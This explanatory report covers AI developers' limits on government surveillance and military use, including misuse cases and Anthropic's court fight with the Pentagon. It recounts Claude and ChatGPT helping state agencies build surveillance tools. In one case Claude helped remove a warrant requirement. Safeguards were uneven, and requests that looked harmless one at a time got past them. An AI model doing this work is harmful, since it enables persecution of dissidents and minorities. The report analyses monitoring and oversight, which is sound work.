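In 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit interception to what is necessary and proportionate, whatever a person's nationality, and he let people in approved countries complain to a special review court. But any later president can revoke such an order. Kristina Irion, who studies data law at the University of Amsterdam, wants international rules against AI-powered mass surveillance because national protections leave foreigners exposed.

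### When a foreign law permits surveillance of dissidents

The law in a foreign customer's country can be far more permissive. Suppose the customer is an interior ministry, and an emergency law lets police intercept the communications of anyone who "harms national unity". If officials use that law to watch peaceful critics, a contract for any lawful use would let the ministry have a model summarise those critics' calls.

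International human rights law sets a higher standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN treaties, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. UN human rights bodies generally apply three tests, and the interception has to pass all of them:

- Legality means that the rules are public, clear enough for people to know when officials may watch them, and backed by real limits on those officials. "Harms national unity" fails, because it could describe almost any criticism of the government.
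- Necessity means that officials need the surveillance for a legitimate aim, such as preventing an attack. Silencing peaceful critics is not a legitimate aim, so a more precisely written law would still fail.
- Proportionality means that the intrusion is no greater than the aim justifies. Summarising every call in the province to find a few bombers would probably fail if police could start with known suspects.

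The European Court of Human Rights applied similar standards to Russia in 2015. Russian law required a judge's approval for phone taps, but the security services had direct access to mobile networks and could listen without showing anyone the approval. The court held that this system violated the right to privacy, even though the editor who brought the case could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone. A developer that reads only the text of a customer's law could therefore miss that the customer's agencies are able to bypass the approval it requires.

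Some mass interception passes these tests. In a 2021 case against Britain, the same court accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, provided that an independent body approves it and others supervise each stage. The UN treaty also lets a state suspend some obligations, including those on privacy, during an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The ministry might be able to justify intercepting a district's calls for a few weeks during an armed uprising, but it could not justify an open-ended programme that continued after the fighting stopped.

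If a law openly targets peaceful critics, a developer can refuse to work with the ministry without resolving difficult questions about whether the surveillance is proportionate. A well-drafted law is harder to judge. For example, a statute might permit interception only of suspected terrorists, with a judge's approval, while the police label opposition organisers as terrorists. The developer would then need to know whose calls the ministry was summarising.

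## Whether developers can see what government customers do

A developer would need to see the calls, or at least the instructions analysts gave the model, to tell whether the interior ministry was listening to terrorists or to its critics. Whether the developer can see either depends on where the model runs and who keeps the records.

| Deployment | What the developer can see | What it may miss | Example |
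|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Prompts, answers and some account details | Who the user works for, and what happens to the output | A consultant building Mali's phone surveillance platform |
| Contracted cloud service | Often nothing, because the cloud company keeps the records | Nearly everything, unless the cloud company shares them | The Israeli military's use of OpenAI's models through Azure |
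| Classified network | Nothing, in Anthropic's case; OpenAI says it sees enough to verify its limits | The purpose of a request | The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing | Everything, including who has a copy | A protest-monitoring tool built on Meta's Llama |

Developers' access to usage records varies most with contracted cloud services, because each contract determines who may read the records. Even a developer that sells directly to a government may not be able to see how its model is used. The Pentagon's chatbot portal has a custom version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), which went through months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff can read what soldiers type into it.

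A developer that releases downloadable weights may learn of a government user only from a competitor. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that OpenAI learned of the protest-monitoring tool only because someone used ChatGPT to fix the tool's code, and that OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had used it. Meta would have had no logs to check either, because the code ran Llama outside Meta's services.

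### Claude on classified networks

The clearest evidence about classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, alter or shut down a deployed model, or use technical means to enforce its usage policy.

Anthropic supplied much of this evidence itself, but there are good reasons to believe it. Emil Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. To answer him, Anthropic had to show that it had no such control, which meant admitting that it could not check whether the department was following the contract. The government had a strong incentive to find evidence of hidden access and produced none.

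Someone can presumably read the risk scores, most likely the department or one of its contractors, so the scores could help an inspector even though they are useless to Anthropic.

Anthropic doesn't learn much from the tests of each new model either. The testers use prompts that imitate real tasks, but Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. It only responds to feedback, so it may not find out which tasks the department has in mind.

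A developer in this position can still ask questions, but asking has risks too. An Anthropic executive once commented to one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as one of his reasons for calling the company a security risk. Other developers may now hesitate to ask contractors how agencies use their models.

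### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

OpenAI says it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic could not do. When it announced its own classified agreement in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon did not cross OpenAI's red lines. It was relying on its cloud-only deployment, security-cleared staff and safety filters, including classifiers (programs that check the model's traffic for forbidden uses).

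Whether a developer can see what government customers do depends on whether its own software and staff can reach the traffic. Running a model in the cloud does not by itself show that they can. Anthropic saw none of the traffic from Claude Gov, although cloud companies took part in deploying it.

Classifiers could do more, if OpenAI really controls them. A classifier could probably recognise a request to list everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. It would have more trouble judging a request to find phones that are often near one another, since the analyst might be looking for a militia abroad and the data might not show which phones belong to Americans. OpenAI's contract bans only "intentional" domestic surveillance, and a prompt seldom reveals an analyst's intentions.

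Cleared staff could question the analyst, which a classifier cannot do. But they would normally see only what the department allowed, and secrecy rules could stop them from sharing what they found with colleagues who lack clearances. OpenAI has not said how many prompts these employees read or who decides whether a suspicious one breaks the contract.

Outsiders have little evidence to check any of this against. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives first defended the deal largely in posts on X. It also reported that, in the contract papers released since then, the government blacked out the section on oversight and everything under the heading about testing and refining OpenAI's models for national security work.

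In a memo to his employees, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". He wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's classifiers can do.

The Pentagon's behaviour is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim. Michael objected to a supplier that could interfere with a model during a war, but a company that runs and updates classifiers on a classified system has more power to interfere than Anthropic had. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the risk it feared from Anthropic, perhaps because it trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI has less control than it implied in its announcement.

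OpenAI's later statements were more modest. In July 2026 it published principles for national security work, which mention "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". They also say the company is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and assign that job mainly to government officials. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles apply to OpenAI's existing Pentagon work.

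The July principles make it harder to read the February claim as a promise that OpenAI watches everything. They don't flatly contradict it, because the sentence about limited visibility doesn't name the Pentagon contract. OpenAI can probably catch some obvious breaches, but it has not shown that it could catch an agency that worded its requests in ordinary analytical language.

### Mali's phone surveillance platform

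Developers see far more of what happens on ordinary accounts than on those of government customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company stopped between January and July, the most alarming of which was in Mali.

One Claude subscriber used the model to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice after they switch SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer who has been meeting in secret. Officers can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model.

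Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and Anthropic says the subscriber designed the platform to get around this. The part that writes the dossiers originally required a warrant, but the subscriber had that requirement removed, so officers can now request a dossier without showing any legal authority.

Anthropic says the subscriber was "likely" an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who was working with the state intelligence service. It reports no refusals by Claude in this case. Banning the account ended Claude's engineering help to the subscriber but did not stop the deployment of the platform, which runs on local computers with other models.

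None of this required sending intercepted calls through Claude. Anthropic's logs would have contained software work, much of which could look like work for a phone company. But a request to remove a warrant check from a tool that writes dossiers on phone users is hard to mistake for ordinary phone company work. Anthropic hasn't said how long the consultant worked on the platform before the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have acted sooner.

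### The Iranian accounts

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran. It has high confidence that both units were associated with the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, partly because they responded to instructions from senior officials.

One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a new interface for Arman, a case-management system whose files record a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and have a tab for "action". It also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 accounts belonging to opposition figures and Iranians abroad. The other unit, in Qom, used Claude to build tools for identifying the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. One of its tools was a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks.

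Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of the requests to build surveillance software. The bans cut both units off from further help, but by then the Qom unit had used its browser extension to collect identities on a large scale. Anthropic does not report that the extension or Arman has stopped working.

Another Iranian user, who was building spyware to use against people in Iran, got a similar mix of responses. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well on requests that looked harmless one at a time. Refusals seem to depend heavily on how malicious a request sounds, which is a poor guide to how a security agency will use the result.

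### The China-linked dossiers

Four of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report had links to China. The company was less sure who was behind some of them.

| People targeted | Who was probably responsible | What Claude did | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiled possible informants, drafted messages to them in Arabic and translated their replies | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas |
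| Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A group aligned with the Chinese government (no confidence level given) | Wrote dossiers that listed weaknesses officials could exploit | Nothing reported |
| Petitioners, Hong Kong democrats and Uyghur organisations | A city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau (no confidence level given) | Wrote daily briefings and guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first |
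| Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) | Scored articles by political sensitivity and wrote briefings for officials | Nothing reported |

Anthropic describes religious dossiers compiled by a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once occupied many teams of analysts. In some of its prompts, the group told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult". One user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, but few government customers will identify themselves this clearly.

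In the third case, "control" could mean stopping a person from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. The state security bureau also wanted details of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, including where it would start and finish. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Claude refused one request but later largely fulfilled it, and elsewhere it complied across many sessions without intervention.

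The company banned the accounts in all four cases. It has not reported whether the agencies and contractors continued their work with other models, which many of them could easily have done.

### Similar cases from OpenAI

In the main Chinese case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT's refusal made little difference. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

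The user's other reports described a much larger operation, with 300 staff in one province alone. Its methods included filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended and posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic abroad. One report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a tweet in support of Taiwan. The user also claimed that teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that they could run on their own computers. OpenAI banned the account, but as far as anyone can tell, the operation lost little more than help with editing its reports.

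The earlier Chinese cases were smaller. OpenAI reported in 2025 that one apparently state-linked user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of China's government, and that another asked for the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which answered neither question, and OpenAI banned both users.

OpenAI has also found that the groups it bans increasingly use several AI models, so each developer sees only part of the work. Sharing information helps, and both companies say they do it, but no developer can share records of a model that runs on a police force's own server.

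Bans seem to work best when they come early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform, probably for customers in the Gulf, while the project was still a pilot. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages of the vendor's surveillance process had reached real targets. Once a tool is finished, a ban mostly prevents maintenance and improvements. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users move to open-source models once Anthropic makes their work too difficult (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

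### Missed cases, mistakes and victims

Readers can't tell from these reports how common state abuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and OpenAI called its 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". If next year's reports describe twice as many operations, abuse may have doubled, or the companies may have become better at finding it.

The published surveillance cases are also skewed towards ordinary accounts, which the companies can read. Most involve China and Iran, whose security services cannot openly buy American models. The absence of American or Israeli agencies that use models under contract is therefore not evidence that those agencies behave well.

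Neither company gives error rates for its detection. When the activity a filter looks for is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of its flags wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 10 million users, of whom 100 are building surveillance tools for a state. If its filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Human investigators can sort these out, but only by reading the conversations of thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

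Some of what investigators read may also be untrue, because officials exaggerate to impress their superiors and contractors do so to win business. OpenAI tested its user's claims by searching for a hashtag mentioned in one of the progress reports. It found the hashtag on several sites, next to memes attacking Takaichi that hardly anyone had viewed, but it could not prove or disprove all the other claims. Investigators can check claims about propaganda this way because propaganda has to be published, but they have nothing to search for if the police put a petitioner's name on a watchlist.

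The reports contain the least information about the victims. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360. It is also unclear what happened to the ten Chinese citizens named in Claude's guidance. Anthropic says it shares information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but does not mention warning the people targeted. WhatsApp did warn users it believed spyware customers had targeted. A warning from an American company could put someone in China in more danger, but it would often be safe and useful for activists in Vancouver or Oslo.

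### What closer monitoring would cost

Anthropic could describe Lakana 360 in detail because it could examine a subscriber's work. The same access covers lawyers' conversations about their clients and journalists' conversations about their sources. Governments can also demand the logs that developers keep to detect abuse by governments.

Keeping transcripts for review is a particular problem with foreign customers. If an American developer kept the interior ministry's transcripts, US intelligence agencies might be able to obtain them under Section 702 or its replacement. Two governments could then read the calls of people in the province. The ministry would have a legitimate reason to refuse, even if it also had something to hide.

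Military prompts are sensitive even without the model's answers. A week of questions about one foreign general would show an enemy whom the United States was watching and what it did not yet know. Each additional reader raises the risk of a leak, though clearances reduce it. Agencies also worry that a supplier who knows about their operations will use that knowledge to bargain with them or embarrass them.

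The department could share some useful information without showing Anthropic any prompts, such as monthly totals of the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. A sudden rise would give the company a reason to ask questions. Low totals would offer little reassurance, because outsiders don't know how well the scores identify surveillance.

### Independent audits

An independent auditor could read the prompts without giving the developer access to them. OpenAI's principles propose something close to this for high-risk work. Government officials with the right authority and expertise would oversee how an agency used the model, using audit logs, classifiers or AI tools where necessary.

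Such officials can have the clearances and legal powers that a company lacks, but they also work for the government they are checking. Unless the contract gives them a wider task, they would normally check only whether an agency broke the law. An agency could lawfully buy a city's location data and profile its residents with a model, yet still break a developer's limit on surveillance. The auditor therefore needs the text of the limit as well as the logs.

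The auditor would need to read only some of the sessions. If 1% of an agency's sessions broke the limit, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one session in 10,000 did, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. Random sampling can therefore reveal a routine practice but will usually miss one officer spying on a former partner. To find cases like that, the auditor could start with the prompts that have the highest risk scores. Either method works only if the system creates the logs automatically and the auditor, rather than the agency, chooses what to read.

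In October 2026 OpenAI told California's governor that it supported requiring annual independent audits of AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If such an audit covered government work, it could test whether OpenAI's classifiers recognise surveillance and whether anyone follows up what they flag. That would do more to settle the dispute over its Pentagon contract than further public statements from either side. Broadband Breakfast also notes that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology is pressing for audits that can change how companies behave. That condition is sensible, given how seldom anything happened after American officials learned that a foreign army might have misused its weapons.

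No audit would have covered Lakana 360, because its builder had an ordinary subscription and the finished platform doesn't use Claude. In the interior ministry's country, an official auditor might answer to the same minister as the police. The developer could instead make the sale conditional on an outside auditor whom the ministry could neither choose nor dismiss. The auditor would have the right to tell the developer that a breach had occurred, without revealing whose calls were involved. If the ministry refused, the developer would know before signing that it would probably never find out whose calls its model was summarising.

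## What happened when Anthropic held to its limits against the US government

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Rather than just buying from another developer, the US government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to national security. A court in California found most of these measures unlawful in August, but a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the one that matters most to the Pentagon.

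### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

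The two threats were hard to reconcile. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a government would have little reason to force a company it suspected of sabotage to keep supplying it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not suggest that the model was insecure. Because he chose the designation, neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can override a developer's usage policy.

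On 27 February, the day after Amodei's public refusal and more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would stop a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

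Agencies began to comply within hours. State Department officials passed on instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The government's housing finance regulator, which has no military role, ended all use of Anthropic's products.

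Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems.

### The Pentagon's written reasons

Nearly all the reasoning behind the designation comes from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. It is dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael argued that during the talks Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat". The table compares his main reasons with the evidence in the California case.

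| Michael's reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It cannot reach a deployed model, and the government later dropped this claim |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added data | A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon tests each new one |
| Anthropic wanted to approve military decisions | It had offered to consider exceptions to its limits on request |
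| Anthropic became hostile in the press during private talks | Both sides had aired their views in public |
| Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an operation | One executive made a comment to a contractor; the record does not explain what it meant |

The last episode is the most disputed. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the Washington court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the part its technology played in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

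Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to interfere with the raid. A commander could reasonably dislike a supplier asking about a secret operation, but a question to a contractor is weak evidence that a company plans sabotage.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Congress has sent challenges under them to different courts.

The older law, section 3252 of the part of the US Code on the armed forces, dates from 2011. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Companies can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court.

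The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may do such things, and its list of verbs includes "manipulate". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion and that only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear the case.

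Anthropic therefore sued in both places on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The administration then withdrew the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk noted that the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to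 work with other agencies.

### The California judgment

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252.

The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memorandum, Michael complained about its conduct in the press. Government lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret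 changes to the model whatever the contract said. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by signing.

Lin's reading of one piece of evidence is open to question. The government said that Michael's 4 March email about being "very close" to a deal proved that it did not object to Anthropic's speech. Lin replied that officials could have wanted to punish the company publicly and then quietly make a deal with it. The email badly weakens the claim that Michael feared sabotage. But it also suggests that the department would have tolerated a critic who accepted its terms, so Anthropic's refusal of those terms looks like at least part of the motive.

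Lin found that fair procedure required the government to give Anthropic notice and hear its side before attaching such a damaging label and taking away its right to compete for federal work. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to deployed models. Lin also saw no emergency that justified skipping notice and a hearing, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which had required the Pentagon to give such notice before labelling Hesai a "Chinese military company".

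In her view, Section 3252 is about covert attacks. A vendor that openly insists on a contract term does not become an adversary by being stubborn. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and his department's own rules require. He told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not discuss any. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, who had not been negotiating with the company.

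The ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case for Lin to decide, because government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. They suggested that Lin should assume he had not meant what he wrote.

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment also doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude or to keep any contract it can lawfully end.

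### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the 2018 law covers a supplier that manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

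Anthropic had argued that it has no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely forever on models "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same facts and been reassured by the Pentagon's testing of each new model. Testing reduces the danger, but a model can pass every test and still refuse an unusual request later.

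However, every AI developer trains its models, so Katsas's reasoning could apply to any of them. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly in openly wanting to limit two uses, and it had written those limits into a contract rather than training them into the model. OpenAI, which says it controls safety filters on the Pentagon's classified system, might fit the majority's definition better than Anthropic does. If so, the law gives the secretary of war wide discretion over whom to exclude.

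The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly:

- It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.
- It allowed the department to give notice afterwards because of the need to act quickly. Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth rejected its objections on 3 June.
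- It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower solution.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that all of them describe deliberate, deceptive subversion. She thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

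Lawyers have good arguments for both readings. "Manipulate" adds little to the verbs around it if it covers only deceptive sabotage, as Henderson thought, but a reading that covers anything a supplier does to make a product less useful to the military could turn many ordinary product decisions into security risks. The second problem seems more serious, because it would be odd for Congress to use a law against infiltration to give officials power over suppliers' contract terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

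### How both rulings can stand

The courts ruled on different orders, so the government can obey both rulings. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

| Order | Whom it restricts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | Unlawful (California) |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful (California) |
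| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and contractors that put Claude into its systems | Upheld (D.C. Circuit) |

The two courts disagree about free speech. Lin thought officials were punishing a critic, while Katsas thought they were excluding a supplier that had refused a contract term. They disagree partly because they were judging different actions. Trump's ban reached agencies that had no stake in the Pentagon's contract, so it looks more like punishment than excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems does. But the same officials took all these steps within a few days, and a higher court may eventually have to decide what their motive was.

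A supplier in Anthropic's position can still criticise the government, sell to civilian agencies and do business with private companies. It can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it risks losing its own contract and its business from other companies' defence work.

The effect on contractors is less clear. Government lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, or even from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those assurances do not cover the designation still in force. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.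 A cautious contractor might therefore stop using Claude even for work the government has no power to restrict.

### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in late November.

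In April the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the appeal has resumed or whether the government has appealed the August judgment. Unless a court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems indefinitely.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. It estimated the loss in 2026 at several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. The damage had already spread beyond defence. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration.

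These are the company's own estimates of what would happen if every measure took effect, and Lin's temporary order blocked most of the measures after a month. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. It is unclear how much business Anthropic has lost, but the dispute evidently has not crippled it.

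Parts of the government also kept asking for Anthropic's models. On 7 April, the company announced that it would use a new model, Mythos, to help find and fix weaknesses in important software. It gave government partners access, and ten days later Amodei held senior-level talks with the White House that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". News reports cited in the judgment said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

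Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a developer can hold to its limits more easily when the government badly wants its next model, because it then has more bargaining power than a company whose product is easy to replace.

### How other suppliers responded

There is little evidence that the case made other developers give up limits, and no developer is known to have withdrawn one because of it. Hegseth said on 24 February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so some of them had apparently accepted the Pentagon's position before it punished anyone. Seven companies had agreed to classified work by May. They may have feared a designation, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to sign.

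OpenAI negotiated stronger wording on surveillance within days of the blacklisting, which suggests that the threat did not stop every developer from seeking limits. But OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes". Other developers might conclude that the Pentagon will discuss written limits if they first accept that term.

There is better evidence that companies became afraid. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen, and feared they would be treated the same way without any findings against them. In a separate brief, 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the measures would discourage open professional debate about AI's dangers.

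Companies supported Anthropic through their trade associations, despite any fear of the government. The D.C. Circuit's docket for April lists fifteen briefs on Anthropic's side and one on the government's. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties organisations, former military leaders and the technology industry's trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity. Neither company filed one in its own name, which could reflect caution towards a powerful customer or reluctance to help a competitor.

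The most likely lasting effect is that the public will hear less about disputes between contractors and the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising them, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's limits comes from its public refusal and the lawsuits that followed. If a developer gave way or won a concession in private, outsiders would have far less information with which to judge what it did.

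### Punishment or a buyer's choice

Supporters of the government see the case as a dispute about what a customer may demand. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On this view, the Pentagon had a right to go elsewhere after Anthropic exercised its right to refuse.

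This argument applies to much of what the Pentagon did. No supplier is entitled to a military contract. A buyer can also care what its contractors put into the products they sell it, as a hospital might refuse equipment containing a part it doesn't trust.

But as Lawfare points out, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic, accepted Amodei's offer to help with the move, and told its contractors not to use Claude in its systems. By calling the company a national security risk, the Pentagon also frightened customers it had no authority over.

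The rest of the government's campaign had even less to do with buying. A military customer has no commercial reason to stop a housing regulator from using a chatbot, or to forbid its own suppliers from trading with a company it has fallen out with. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went further, because using it would have taken away Anthropic's right to decline the business, a right Thayer accepts.

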